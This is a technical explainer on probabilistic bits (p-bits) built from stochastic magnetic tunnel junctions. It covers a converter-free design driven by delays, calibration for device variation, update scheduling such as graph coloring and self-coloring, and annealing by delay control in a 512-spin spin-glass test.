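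A simplified example, which is not the team's circuit, shows how timing alone can change the odds. An OR gate, which outputs 1 if either input is 1, receives the output of a balanced junction and a delayed copy of that output. With no delay, the two inputs are identical, so the gate outputs 1 half the time. With a very long delay, the inputs are effectively independent, so both are 0 only a quarter of the time and the chance of a 1 rises to 75%.

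For delays in between, the result depends on the junction's relaxation time t. The gate outputs 0 only if the junction is at 0 now and was also at 0 a time d ago. The chance that it is at 0 now is 1/2. Given that, the chance that it was also at 0 earlier is (1 + exp(−d/t))/2. Multiplying the two and subtracting the product from 1 gives

P(1) = 3/4 − (1/4) exp(−d/t)

An AND gate gives the mirror image of these odds, from 50% down to 25%. The table shows the chance of a 1 for two junctions, one twice as slow as the other.

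| Delay | OR, t = 1 nanosecond | OR, t = 2 nanoseconds | AND, t = 1 nanosecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 nanoseconds | 59.8% | 55.5% | 40.2% |
| 1 nanosecond | 65.8% | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| 2 nanoseconds | 71.6% | 65.8% | 28.4% |
| 4 nanoseconds | 74.5% | 71.6% | 25.5% |

The same logic underlies stochastic computing, an older technique that represents numbers as the share of 1s in random streams. An AND gate multiplies two such numbers, but only if the streams are independent. Two independent 50% streams give 25%, while two identical ones give 50%. Designers of stochastic computers usually try to avoid correlation between streams, but in the delay example, the amount of correlation sets the odds.

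A working p-bit has to produce odds beyond the middle of the range. In the standard update rule, an input of only 0.55 gives a 75% chance of a 1, and an input of 2 gives 98.2%. Adding more delayed copies would extend the range. If the copies are far enough apart in time to be independent, each one halves the remaining chance of a 0, so an OR of six signals reaches 98.4%.

To match the update rule, the delay in the two-signal OR gate must also follow the curve −t ln(1 − 2 tanh I), where I is the input and t is the relaxation time. The delay is 0.22t for an input of 0.1, 0.87t for 0.3 and 2.58t for 0.5. Equal steps in the delay therefore produce unequal steps in the odds, and a practical circuit would have to correct for this or tolerate it. Onizawa and Hanyu place DAC-free p-bits at "the extreme low-precision limit" of input resolution. They consider them suitable for optimization and probabilistic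 inference, which tolerate coarse inputs and variable timing, but not for work that needs fine numerical control.

A slow junction makes a conventional p-bit slow, but in a design based on delays it can also make the circuit larger, because long delays take up space. The OR gate needs a delay of about three relaxation times to cover 95% of its range. If each logic gate in a chain adds 10 picoseconds, a plausible figure for a modern chip, a junction with a relaxation time of 1 nanosecond would need about 300 gates. One with a relaxation time of 1 millisecond would need about 300 million, so a designer would have to store past samples in clocked memory cells instead.

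### Correcting for differences between junctions

The table also shows how a timing circuit can compensate for uneven manufacturing. At a delay of 1 nanosecond, the faster junction gives 65.8% and the slower one 59.8%. Doubling the slower junction's delay raises its figure to 65.8%. The same correction works at every setting because the odds depend only on the ratio of delay to relaxation time, d/t. If the circuit scales each p-bit's delays to its junction's relaxation time, all the p-bits follow the same curve.

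Calibration needs no analog measurement. In the OR example, a counter could record the fraction of the time, P, that the output is 1 at a known delay d, and the formula d/t = −ln(3 − 4P) would then give the relaxation time t. If the output is 1 for 59.8% of the time, the delay is half the relaxation time.

Measured curves in the release are evidence that the team's circuit can make such a correction, and they are stronger support than a simulation would be. The curves are for p-bits whose junctions have different relaxation times, and they become uniform after compensation. But the release doesn't report how many junctions the team tested, how much their speeds differed or how much variation remained. Those figures matter for a large machine. *Metrics for spin-based computing* (2025) lists countermeasures for bit-to-bit variability among the developments essential for reaching a million p-bits.

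Junctions can also differ in how much of the time they spend at 1, and changing a delay does not fix that. If a junction is at 1 for 55% of the time, the OR gate's output is at 1 for at least 55% of the time, whatever the delay, so it can never produce even odds. An XOR gate can remove most of the bias. If two independent streams are each at 1 for 55% of the time, their XOR is at 1 for 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5% of the time. Tohoku's release describes compensation only for relaxation times, but UC Santa Barbara's announcement of Kemal Selcuk's February 2026 dissertation defense, *Stochastic Nanodevices for Scalable Probabilistic Computing*, describes correcting both device variation and probability bias with "principles of stochastic logic", without analog calibration loops.

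A conventional p-bit needs more correction because the junction, the transistor and the inverter all shape its curve. Differences between them can shift the curve sideways or change its steepness, and the input voltage also disturbs the junction it is meant to control. When the junction only has to act as a coin, mainly its speed and balance need correcting.

Temperature changes could make the calibration inaccurate. Warming from 27 °C to 87 °C makes a junction with a 10 kT barrier relax about five times faster. If the delay stays at the 27 °C relaxation time, the odds in the OR example move from 65.8% to 74.9%. With a circular in-plane junction, they would move only to 66.6%. Variation in the delay line matters less, since a delay 10% too long moves the odds by about 0.9 percentage points.

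### Other p-bits that avoid or relocate the converter

Fully digital p-bits never needed a DAC, so the December 2025 design is new because it removes the converter while keeping the magnetic device. *p-Circuits* (Li, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital chip from Purdue University that has no digital-to-analog or analog-to-digital converters. On this chip, a block called a p-gate reads up to seven neighboring p-bits and their couplings, calculates the weighted sum and looks up the corresponding probability in a stored table. It then compares that probability with a pseudo-random number. For example, with 8-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 255, it could output 1 whenever the random number is below 187, which gives a probability of 73%.

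The Purdue chip is made with an ordinary 65-nanometer process. Its 1,440 p-bits share only 72 p-gates, which saves area. However, the p-bits cannot all update in parallel, so a full update takes 20 clock cycles. The p-gate also needs a many-digit random number for each update, while the DAC-free circuit starts from a single stream of random bits. But the Purdue design needs no new material or device, and its random numbers have the same statistics on every chip.

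*Configurable p-Neurons Using Modular p-Bits* (Bunaiyan, Alsharif and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to separate the source of randomness from the input, as the DAC-free design does. In the magnetic version, two sMTJs in series produce a random voltage at their midpoint, and an amplifier compares it with the input voltage. The input never reaches the junctions, so it can't change how they fluctuate. The junction's resistance also doesn't have to match a transistor's. The team simulated this version but did not build it.

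The odds change smoothly only while the input lies within the range of the random voltage. That range, as a share of the supply voltage, is (R_AP − R_P)/(R_AP + R_P), where R_AP and R_P are a junction's high and low resistances. It is 38% for junctions with resistances of 118 and 53 kilohms, and would reach 60% for a junction whose high resistance is four times its low one. Because the input is still a voltage, a machine that calculates its sums digitally would need a DAC for every p-bit of this kind.

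The same team also built an all-digital version on an FPGA that needs no DAC. It adds two pseudo-random numbers and compares the sum with the input. Like the total of two dice, the sum is most often near the middle, so the chance that the input exceeds it rises along an S-shaped curve without a lookup table. Several p-bits can also share one random number generator. In an AND gate made of three p-bits sharing a generator, the fraction of time spent in each state matched the Boltzmann distribution. Bunaiyan and colleagues report that their p-bits used about a tenth of the FPGA resources of conventional digital ones. They also expect power savings but leave that analysis for later.

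*Intrinsic Annealing in a Hybrid Memristor-Magnetic Tunnel Junction* describes the opposite approach, which stores the couplings in analog form. The prototype has a grid of memristors, which are resistors with programmable values. A voltage across the grid drives a current through each memristor, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up, so the wiring can compute a weighted sum. The same voltage biases the sMTJs. This design has no digital sum to convert for each p-bit, but the accuracy of its couplings depends on how precisely the memristors can be programmed.

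### When uneven timing helps

*GPU-accelerated simulated annealing based on p-bits with real-world device-variability modeling*, also by Onizawa and Hanyu, reports simulations in which differences between devices, which engineers usually treat as a defect, had mixed effects. The simulations used Max-Cut problems with 800 to 20,000 points and varied three properties of the p-bits: when each one updates, how steeply it responds to its input, and how far its response curve is shifted sideways.

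Uneven timing helped the simplest algorithm, in which all the p-bits normally update at once. Simultaneous updates can cause oscillation, because two p-bits that should have opposite values but currently match may both flip and still match. On one 800-point problem, the energy remained unstable with a timing spread of half an update cycle, but fell steadily to nearly the best value with a spread of a full cycle. Onizawa and Hanyu think the uneven timing helped by breaking up the synchronized flipping.

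They also tested two improved algorithms. One averages each p-bit's input over four steps, and in the other a p-bit keeps its old input half the time. Timing variation made little difference to either, and in most cases both still found better solutions than the simple algorithm did with timing variation. Other kinds of variation were more harmful. When the p-bits differed in steepness, the averaging algorithm converged more slowly and ended at higher energies. Uneven timing mainly made up for a weakness in the simple algorithm, so the study doesn't show that variation is useful in general.

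Compensating for a junction's speed, as the OR example does, would not remove this unevenness. Doubling the delay gives the slower junction the right odds, but its output still changes half as often as the faster one's, so a network of compensated p-bits would still update at scattered times. The announcement of Selcuk's defense lists different fluctuation speeds and random switching times among the properties that his algorithms exploit.

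## How can many p-bits update at once without spoiling the result?

The update rule gives the right odds only if each p-bit reacts to the current values of its neighbors. If two connected p-bits update at once, each reacts to a value that the other is replacing. In the two-p-bit network with a coupling of 1 and β = 1, each p-bit copies the value it sees with probability p = 88.1%, so the two agree 88.1% of the time when they take turns.

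Now suppose that both update together at every step. If they currently agree, they will agree again if both copy or neither does, which has probability p² + (1 − p)² = 79.0%. If they currently disagree and both copy, they swap values and still disagree. They come to agree only if exactly one of them copies, which has probability 2p(1 − p) = 21.0%. In the long run, the share of time in agreement, a, therefore satisfies

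a = 0.79a + 0.21(1 − a)

Two coupled p-bits that update at the same time agree 50% of the time, as if there were no coupling. A stronger coupling doesn't change this, because the chance that an agreeing pair stays in agreement and the chance that a disagreeing pair comes to agree always add up to 1. It only makes each stretch of agreement or disagreement last longer. At β = 2, a disagreeing pair keeps swapping values for about 28 steps on average before it agrees.

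*Phase Transitions of Cellular Automata* (2014) gives the general formula for symmetrically coupled networks whose p-bits all update at once. Without biases, the probability of a configuration is proportional to the product of cosh(Iᵢ) over all the p-bits, where Iᵢ is the input of p-bit i. For the pair, this product is the same in all four configurations, which confirms the 50%.

The formula gives an even worse result for the four-point Max-Cut problem, the square with one diagonal. At β = 1, a network that updates one p-bit at a time spends 63.4% of its time on the best cut. If all four p-bits update together, it spends only 2.1% of its time there and 91.3% with all four points in the same group, where no edge is cut. Matching p-bits all flip together and still match, an oscillation that uneven timing can break up.

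Lee, Chowdhury and Camsari (2024), in *Noise-augmented Chaotic Ising Machines for Combinatorial Optimization and Sampling*, calculated the effect of parallel updates on a circuit of five p-bits that adds three one-digit binary numbers. The distribution no longer matched the truth table, because the couplings can make the network alternate between two wrong sums. When all three inputs are 1 and both output digits are 0, every p-bit is strongly pushed to flip. After they flip, the inputs are all 0 and the output is 3, and every p-bit is strongly pushed to flip back.

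Large problems fail in the same way. In *Enhanced Convergence in p-bit Based Simulated Annealing with Partial Deactivation* (2026, first published in 2024), Onizawa and Hanyu simulated fully parallel annealing on 16 Max-Cut problems with 800 to 5,000 points. On one 800-point problem, the average value of all the p-bits began to swing between −1 and +1 at every step as the network cooled, and all 100 trials ended with no edges cut. Over the 16 problems, the average result was 0.8% of the best known cut.

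The two improved algorithms they also tested with uneven timing come from this study. Letting p-bits keep their old inputs 10% to 60% of the time, depending on the problem, raised the average to 98.4%, and averaging the inputs raised it to 98.3%. Ordinary simulated annealing, which updates serially, reached 44.4% in the same 1,000 cycles, so updating in parallel can help a lot if the oscillation can be avoided. These were optimization tests, though, and a good cut doesn't show that the network visits every configuration with the right probability, as inference requires.

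### Graph coloring

Graph coloring is the standard way to update many p-bits at once while keeping the probabilities exact. A program gives each p-bit a color so that no two connected p-bits share one. The p-bits of one color update together, then those of the next color, and so on. This is equivalent to updating them one at a time, because no p-bit's input includes the value of another p-bit of the same color.

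In the square with one diagonal, B and D aren't connected, so they can share a color. A and C each need their own, for a total of three. A flat grid in which each p-bit connects to its four nearest neighbors needs only two colors, arranged like a checkerboard, so half the p-bits can update at once however large the grid is.

Finding the smallest possible number of colors is hard for a large network, but a simple method is usually good enough. A "greedy" program goes through the p-bits in order and gives each the first color that none of its neighbors has yet. It needs at most one more color than the largest number of neighbors any p-bit has. *An improved update rule for probabilistic computers* (2025) describes hardware in which the color groups run on copies of the same clock, each shifted slightly in time, so that every p-bit updates once per clock cycle.

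Coloring has drawbacks. The program has to find a new coloring whenever the pattern of connections changes, and the chip has to deliver precisely timed clock signals to every p-bit. Coloring also helps less as the number of connections grows. If every p-bit connects to every other, each needs its own color and no two can update at once. Designers can sometimes avoid this by using more p-bits with fewer connections each, a trade that *A full-stack view of probabilistic computing with p-bits* (2023) calls almost always favorable.

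### Self-coloring

In self-coloring, each magnetic junction switches at its own random times instead of on a schedule, so the p-bits updating at any instant are mostly not neighbors. They act like a color group, but the groups don't have to be calculated in advance or recalculated when the couplings change.

Before the idea had a name, *Scalable Emulation of Sign-Problem-Free Hamiltonians with Room Temperature p-bits* (2018) suggested that hardware without a clock "seems to satisfy the requirement of sequential updating naturally". In 2019, Camsari and colleagues raised the same possibility but expected that most applications would use a clock and update connected p-bits in sequence, because circuits without a clock are rare in digital technology.

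P-bits that update at independent random times almost never do so at exactly the same moment, so the practical problem is delay. After a p-bit changes, its new value has to reach its neighbors and change their weighted sums. A neighbor that updates before this happens uses an old value, which has the same effect as a simultaneous update. The risk of this depends on the ratio of the delay, d, to the average time between a p-bit's updates, τ. If updates come at random, the chance that a given neighbor has updated within the last d is 1 − exp(−d/τ), and the chance that at least one of k neighbors has done so is 1 − exp(−kd/τ).

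A formula also gives how often the two p-bits agree when both values arrive late. With w = 1/cosh β and x = d/τ, the average product of the two outputs is tanh β / (cosh wx + w sinh wx). The share of time in agreement is half the sum of 1 and this average. The table uses β = 1.

| Delay as a share of the update interval (d/τ) | Chance that one given neighbor has just updated | Chance that at least one of six neighbors has | Agreement of the two-p-bit network |
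|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 88.1% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 5.8% | 87.9% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 45.1% | 86.5% |
| 0.25 | 22.1% | 77.7% | 84.0% |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 95.0% | 80.1% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 99.8% | 72.8% |

The error grows gradually, and more slowly than the number of late updates, because a neighbor that has just updated often keeps its value, so the old information is still correct. But a p-bit with many neighbors is more likely to use a wrong value, so densely connected networks need a smaller ratio.

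*Hardware Design for Autonomous Bayesian Networks* (2020) calls a short delay a key design rule for p-computers without a clock. *Emergent Synaptic Plasticity from Tunable Dynamics of Probabilistic Bits* (2025) reports that most research on p-computers has assumed the delay is short. Slow junctions satisfy the rule easily. With a delay of 5 nanoseconds and an update every millisecond, d/τ is 0.000005. The rule is harder to satisfy with the fast junctions that would make a p-computer competitive. If a junction produces a new value every 5 nanoseconds, the same delay raises the ratio to 1. Beyond some point, then, faster junctions are useful only if the wiring and summing circuits get faster too.

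Random timing also cannot replace a schedule when the order of updates matters, as it does in networks with one-way links from causes to effects. *Hardware Design for Autonomous Bayesian Networks* compares two p-bit circuits that run without a clock. Both worked for symmetric networks, but only one was generally suitable for networks with one-way links.

### Do converters make p-bits act together?

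Live Science attributed self-coloring to the removal of the DACs. According to its article, p-bits with DACs all "feel this push at the same time", so they may all produce an output at once. In the new design, each p-bit's local circuit has its own timing.

The second half of this explanation is right, but the first half is wrong about which component is responsible. A converter sets a p-bit's odds but not when it changes, because the junction in a conventional p-bit switches at random times whatever the input voltage. The eight p-bits that factored numbers in 2019 received their inputs through a converter and still updated without a clock. All-digital p-bits on a programmable chip (FPGA) have no converters, yet many update in step because they share a clock.

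*PASS* (Patel, Canoza and colleagues, 2024) describes the clearest counterexample, a chip from the University of California, Berkeley, with 256 p-bits. Each p-bit has its own DAC, and the p-bits update without a clock. The DACs are also fast, switching in under 10 picoseconds.

P-bits with DACs receive their new inputs at the same moment if a clocked processor calculates all the weighted sums and then loads all the converters at once. The processor causes this timing, and the same would happen if it sent binary numbers to p-bits without DACs. Tohoku University did not claim in its release that converters synchronize p-bits.

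### Earlier machines without a schedule

Researchers had tested random timing at a larger scale years before the DAC-free design. Sutton, Faria and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Probabilistic Coprocessing with Petaflips per Second*, emulated up to 8,100 p-bits on an FPGA rented through Amazon's cloud service. The FPGA had a clock, but every p-bit could flip at every step, and no schedule kept neighboring p-bits from updating at the same time. The probability that a p-bit with no input would flip at a given step corresponded to the delay-to-update ratio.

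The first test was a Max-Cut problem on a 90-by-90 grid whose best solution was a picture of letters. The picture never formed at a ratio of 1. It began to appear at 1/2, and the network reached the right solution at 1/4. The second test was more demanding because reproducing the average magnetization of a chain of quantum spins requires correct probabilities, not just one good answer. It needed a ratio of about 1/8 to 1/12.

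On a grid, a clocked machine with two colors updates half its p-bits per clock cycle, while a machine without a schedule, at a ratio of 1/4, updates a quarter of them in the time a signal takes to reach a neighbor. The machine without a schedule is therefore faster only if signals take less than half a clock cycle. Sutton and colleagues thought this realistic for simple connections between nearest neighbors, where short wires respond in 10 to 100 picoseconds.

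They also built a network of 500 p-bits, each connected to all the others, and found that the benefit shrank. If the safe ratio is inversely proportional to the number of neighbors, doubling the number of p-bits in such a network halves how often each one can update, so the total number of updates per second stays the same. Both self-coloring and graph coloring therefore work best on sparse networks.

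Aadit, Grimaldi and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-inspired Ising Computing with Ring Oscillator Activated p-bits*, came closer to true random timing. They used ten ring oscillators to drive 800 p-bits on an FPGA. A ring oscillator is a loop of logic gates that switches back and forth at a rate set by the loop's length. The oscillators ran at different frequencies, from 5 to 17 megahertz, and were not aligned. The team compared this machine with a colored, clocked version on the same chip, using 100 optimization problems with known solutions at each of nine sizes.

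Solution time grew with problem size in much the same way on both machines, although the random one, which had no common clock, made some updates with late information. Both were roughly 100,000 times faster than one-at-a-time sampling in Python on an ordinary processor, but the colored machine was better in every case. The random machine also benefited from coloring. Its p-bits formed two groups with connections only between the groups, and the team prevented the worst collisions by never giving the same oscillator to p-bits in different groups.

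Patel and colleagues reported a much larger advantage for random timing. In simulations of fully connected problems with 150 variables, their scheme found solutions about 200 times faster than a clocked one with the same average update time per p-bit. But the clocked scheme updated only one variable per tick, so it made about 1/150 as many updates in the same time. A real clocked machine could tick faster than the p-bits fluctuate, up to the limit set by its circuit delay. The speedup therefore reflects parallel updates more than the lack of a clock.

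The groups behind the DAC-free design had already used magnetic junctions for timing. In *CMOS + stochastic nanomagnets*, Singh, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) connected five junctions to an FPGA and used the junctions' random switching to clock digital p-bits. In a five-p-bit adder, the measured distribution kept approaching the correct one over a million rounds of updates. The junctions had relaxation times of 1 to 20 milliseconds, so the digital circuits had ample time to pass on each new value. These digital p-bits didn't need DACs to set their odds, but each needed a lookup table, a pseudo-random number generator and a comparator.

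Both random timing without a schedule and the use of junctions to provide it therefore predate December 2025. The new element appears to be a p-bit whose junction supplies both the random bits and the random timing, with adjustable delays replacing the converter and most of the digital logic. These delays are inside the p-bit and set its odds, unlike the delay between p-bits that limits self-coloring. Neither Tohoku University's release nor OPUS Lab's notice gives a delay-to-update ratio or a comparison with a colored schedule, so it is unclear how well the new circuit avoids collisions when its junctions are fast.

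### The case for keeping a clock

The April 2026 study by Onizawa and Hanyu that varied converter precision also provides the most direct evidence against asynchronous designs. Both researchers work at the same Tohoku institute as Shunsuke Fukami, one of the DAC-free design's developers. They compared ways of timing the updates on ten Max-Cut problems, assuming that every new value takes 5 nanoseconds to have an effect and giving each method 500 nanoseconds to find a good cut.

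In the asynchronous version, each p-bit updated at random times. In the clocked versions, about a third of the variables updated at each tick, every 5 nanoseconds. These could be a random selection, a block of consecutive variables, or a "strided" set taken at regular intervals through the list. Unlike graph coloring, this method still allows neighbors to update together, but less often, which was enough to stop the oscillation. It also lets one physical p-bit serve three variables in turn.

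The table gives the best result for each method. A cost of 1 means one p-bit and one 12-bit converter for every variable.

| Method | Delay as a share of the update interval | Share of the best known cut | Relative hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous, update every 5 nanoseconds on average | 1 | 86.7% | 0.63 |
| Asynchronous, 7.5 nanoseconds | 0.67 | 93.7% | 1.00 |
| Asynchronous, 10 nanoseconds | 0.5 | 94.9% | 0.75 |
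| Asynchronous, 20 nanoseconds | 0.25 | 94.2% | 0.92 |
| Clocked, random third | 0.33 | 95.3% | 0.31 |
| Clocked, strided third | 0.33 | 95.3% | 0.31 |
| Clocked, consecutive block | 0.33 | 90.3% | 0.21 |

Asynchronous updating was clearly worse when the delay equaled the update interval. Updating less often fixed this, but at an interval of 20 nanoseconds each p-bit updated only about 25 times in the whole run, and the result worsened again. The two best clocked methods did slightly better than the best asynchronous one and used 41% of the resources. The consecutive-block schedule averaged 90.3%, well below most asynchronous settings, although Onizawa and Hanyu also describe it as near the best. The result therefore depends on which variables update together, not just on using a clock.

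Most of the cost advantage comes from sharing p-bits, which is difficult without a schedule. Low-precision converters reduce the cost further with little loss of quality. With converters of at most 4 bits, the random clocked method had a cost of 0.22, compared with 0.67 for the best asynchronous method.

Onizawa and Hanyu argue that removing the converters shifts the main trade-offs from input precision to timing and update rates. Their model halves the cost of a p-bit when it has no converter. Even so, an asynchronous machine with one such p-bit per variable would cost more than twice as much as the clocked machine with 4-bit converters. A machine without converters could match the clocked machine's cost only if it also shared p-bits, or if its p-bits cost much less than the model assumes.

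That second possibility is realistic because the model counts every p-bit equally, whether it is a tiny magnetic device or a large block of digital logic. The model also includes only p-bits and converters, not the circuits that select variables, fetch couplings from memory and generate random numbers. The 5-nanosecond delay is another assumption. A design with short local wires could have a much shorter delay, which would allow faster asynchronous updates, but a clocked machine could then run faster too.

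Onizawa and Hanyu also tried updating the p-bits one at a time on four of the problems. This gave the best cuts, but the differences were not statistically significant. Hardware would need an impractically fast clock to update thousands of p-bits in turn within the same time.

Accepting late information can be worthwhile. In *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, Aadit, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used graph coloring within each chip but let values from other chips arrive late. They found that faster updates could reach a target energy sooner, even though each round achieved less.

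## How does on-chip annealing work, and what did the 512-spin test show?

Annealing a network means cooling it gradually until it settles. The idea comes from materials science, where slow cooling leaves a solid with fewer defects. Programmers have long used a software version, simulated annealing, for optimization.

In the network of two p-bits with a coupling of 1, the p-bits agree 55% of the time at an inverse temperature β of 0.1, hardly more than chance. They agree 88.1% of the time at β = 1 and 99.75% at β = 3. Lowering the temperature strengthens the effect of the coupling, which itself stays the same.

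Two p-bits can't get stuck, because a single flip always repairs a disagreement. Larger networks with conflicting couplings can.

### Why fast cooling fails

For example, a network could have four p-bits, A, B, C and D. The coupling is 3 between A and B and between C and D, 2 between A and C, and −1 between B and D. These couplings can't all be satisfied, because the first three require all four p-bits to have the same value, while the last pushes B and D to differ. The network's lowest energy is −7, reached when only the weakest coupling, between B and D, is unsatisfied.

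Now suppose that A and B are at +1 while C and D are at −1. The energy is −5, and no single flip lowers it, so this configuration is a trap, or local minimum. Flipping A would satisfy its coupling to C but break the stronger one to B, raising the energy to −3. The energy falls to −7 only if B then flips too.

A machine that starts with random values at a very low temperature and updates the p-bits in random order ends in the trap half the time. The table shows why slower cooling does better. For each temperature, it gives the share of time the four p-bits would spend in their best configurations if they ran long enough, and the chance that A flips when it updates in the trap.

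| β | Agreement of the two-p-bit network | Four p-bits: share of time at the lowest energy | Chance that an update of A leaves the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 22.5% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 85.3% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 99.75% | 99.75% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 99.995% | 99.995% | 0.005% |

Around β = 1, A still leaves the trap in about one update out of eight. If the network spends enough time near this value, it becomes more than seven times as likely to be in one of the best configurations as in the trap, so it will probably be in one of them when escapes become rare. By β = 5, A leaves the trap only once in about 22,000 updates.

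Large networks have many traps, and leaving one can take a long series of flips that each raise the energy. Sufficiently slow cooling still leads to the lowest energy, but it can take impractically long, so people usually cool faster and repeat the run. Another option, parallel tempering, runs several copies of the network at different fixed temperatures and occasionally swaps their configurations, so that a good solution from a hotter copy can move to a colder one. The machine then has to calculate every copy's total energy and coordinate the swaps. Delacour and colleagues warn that parallel tempering's advantage over repeated simulated annealing can be modest.

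### Cooling by arithmetic and cooling by voltage

Each p-bit's input is β times its weighted sum, so raising β cools the network. A digital machine can multiply every sum by the larger β, which adds arithmetic to every update, or load new couplings that already include it, which adds memory traffic at every change of temperature. Delacour and colleagues point out that if changing the temperature takes longer than drawing a sample, the hardware loses the advantage of its fast devices.

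The overhead of reloading depends on the machine. A lattice of 8 × 8 × 8 p-bits, each connected to its nearest neighbors, has 1,344 couplings if the edges do not wrap around. At one byte each, ten reloads come to about 13 kilobytes, a trivial amount. The million-p-bit machine that Aadit and colleagues built from programmable chips (FPGAs) has about three million couplings, which take about 2 seconds to load from the host computer. The machine loads them only once per problem. Reloading them for each of the ten temperatures in its schedule would take 20 seconds, compared with one second for a million updates of every p-bit.

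Scaling by β also requires numerical precision. Aadit and colleagues used one binary digit after the point for their three-dimensional test problems, which suits a schedule that rises from 0.5 to 5 in steps of 0.5. They needed six digits for another experiment, at β = 0.09375.

An analog machine can avoid both problems by using one physical quantity as the temperature control for all its p-bits. Iftakher, Levices and colleagues did this with a voltage in *Intrinsic Annealing in a Hybrid Memristor-Magnetic Tunnel Junction Ising Machine* (2025). The current through their grid of programmable resistors, or memristors, represents a p-bit's weighted sum and is proportional to the voltage across the grid. Raising that voltage from 30 or 40 millivolts to about 250 therefore multiplies every weighted sum by six to eight, as a larger β would. The scaled sum then sets how likely a stochastic magnetic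 tunnel junction (sMTJ) is to be in each of its two states.

Reloading the couplings into the memristor grid at every temperature change would have taken hours on this machine. The test problem had 84 nonzero entries in the grid, and the team waited several seconds after each programming pulse for a memristor to settle. The schedule changed the temperature every 50 updates over a run of 7,200 updates.

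The problem was the 24-point weighted Max-Cut described earlier. The machine updated one p-bit at a time, passing every weighted sum to the same junction, and settled after about 7,000 updates. The team repeated the run with three different junctions and found the best cut each time. The machine also solved a coloring problem with ten points and three colors, using 30 p-bits and 1,500 updates.

Each update used a 50-microsecond pulse, so the pulses in a Max-Cut run add up to 0.36 seconds. The whole experiment took longer because laboratory instruments and a Python program passed the signals between separate chips. So the prototype showed that voltage can control the temperature of real devices, but it did not demonstrate fast or parallel operation.

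### Using delays as the temperature control

The DAC-free design changes delays instead of a voltage. According to Tohoku University, gradually varying the delay time inside the p-bit circuit controls the effective temperature.

The simplified OR gate described earlier, in which a longer delay moves the odds further from even, shows how this could work. Suppose each p-bit's delay is proportional to its weighted sum, with an AND gate taking over when the sum is negative. Shrinking all the delays toward zero then makes every p-bit a fair coin regardless of its neighbors, as an infinite temperature would. Lengthening all the delays by the same factor makes every p-bit respond more strongly to its neighbors, as cooling does.

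The next table shows how closely this resembles a true temperature. Delays are in multiples of the junction's relaxation time t, and the last two columns give the β at which the standard update rule would produce the same odds.

| Delay per unit of weighted sum | Chance of a 1, sum of 1 | Chance of a 1, sum of 2 | Equivalent β, sum of 1 | Equivalent β, sum of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1t | 52.4% | 54.5% | 0.048 | 0.045 |
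| 0.5t | 59.8% | 65.8% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 2t | 71.6% | 74.5% | 0.46 | 0.27 |

While the network is hot, the two equivalent values nearly match, so one delay setting acts as one temperature. As the network cools, the values diverge, and p-bits with strong inputs behave as if they were hotter than the rest. This gate also can't get very cold, because its odds never exceed 75%. The mismatch may do little harm in optimization, where only the final answer matters, but it would distort the probabilities that inference depends on.

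How much work this avoids compared with reloading the couplings depends on how the circuit lengthens the delays. If a shared control slows every gate in the delay lines, no stored number has to change and no p-bit needs a multiplication. If each delay line needs its own new setting, the machine still has to send one number per p-bit, instead of one per coupling. In a fully connected network of 512 p-bits, that would be 512 numbers instead of 130,816. Tohoku University mentions only "basic timing settings", which could mean either.

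Using delay to control the annealing temperature also makes the network sensitive to the chip's physical temperature. If the chip warms up and the junctions relax faster, the same delays push the odds further from even, and the network behaves as if the annealing temperature were lower. Moderate errors of this kind may be tolerable. Iftakher and colleagues note that people tune annealing schedules by trial and error to work across many problems, so a run does not need an exact temperature at each step, especially in the hot phase.

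### A spin glass with 512 spins

The group's test problem was a spin glass, an Ising model in which some couplings favor agreement and others favor disagreement, in a disordered pattern that no configuration can fully satisfy. In the standard three-dimensional version, the spins sit on a cubic lattice, and each coupling between neighbors is randomly +1 or −1. On average, half of all squares of four neighboring spins have an odd number of negative couplings, and each of these contains a conflict like the one in the four-p-bit example. Because the squares share edges, resolving a conflict in one tends to move it to a neighboring square.

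The 8 × 8 × 8 lattice had 512 spins. Tohoku University reports that the system converged to its ground state, the configuration with the lowest energy, as the delays changed and the system cooled.

It is unclear whether the 512 p-bits were real junctions, an FPGA emulating p-bits with data from a few measured junctions, or a computer simulation. Tohoku University describes the response curves of individual p-bits as measurements, but says only that the spin-glass result used "the proposed probabilistic-bit (p-bit) circuit". OPUS Lab wrote that the work "demonstrates true on-chip annealing through tunable delay lines", which describes how the annealing was controlled but not how many p-bits were on a chip.

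Other experiments make it more likely that the 512-spin test was an emulation or simulation. *250 Magnetic Tunnel Junctions-Based Probabilistic Ising Machine*, from June 2025, describes a machine with about half as many physical junctions, and the announcement of a 512-junction machine would probably have mentioned the number. The Santa Barbara group also had experience with emulation, since Navid Anjum Aadit, the second author of the DAC-free paper, had led a 2022 project that emulated about 800 freely running magnetic p-bits on an FPGA. This evidence is circumstantial, but unless the group says otherwise, there is too little support for citing the result as a working array of 512 magnetic p-bits.

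### How much one solved problem proves

Even a simulation would be useful evidence that delays can cool a whole network from disorder to an optimal answer. It would show that the response curve was good enough for this problem and, if the p-bits ran without a schedule, that collisions between updates did not ruin the search. However, the test was an easy case for self-coloring, because each spin has at most six neighbors and two colors are enough to schedule the whole lattice.

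Finding the ground state of a three-dimensional spin glass is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. But 512 spins is small enough that the group could check its answer with ordinary software. *A hierarchical approach for computing spin glass ground states* reported in 2001 that software needed 24 seconds for a lattice of 10 × 10 × 10 spins and 135 seconds for one of 12 × 12 × 12. The small size also means that the test gives little evidence about harder problems. In *Computational complexity of three-dimensional Ising spin glass*, Zhang and Kamenev (2025) tested a D-Wave quantum annealer on up to 5,627 spins and found that the effort required grew roughly as 2 to the power N/1000, where N is the number of spins. By that formula, the exponential factor is only 1.4 at 512 spins but about 50 at 5,627.

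Annealing is random, so one success is also weak evidence of reliability. A method that works only 5% of the time would succeed on its first attempt in one case out of twenty. The memristor machine's three successes in three attempts are somewhat better evidence, but a method that works 37% of the time would match that about as often. *Defining and detecting quantum speedup* (2014) describes a more thorough procedure, in which researchers ran at least 1,000 anneals on every problem and counted how many reached the known ground state.

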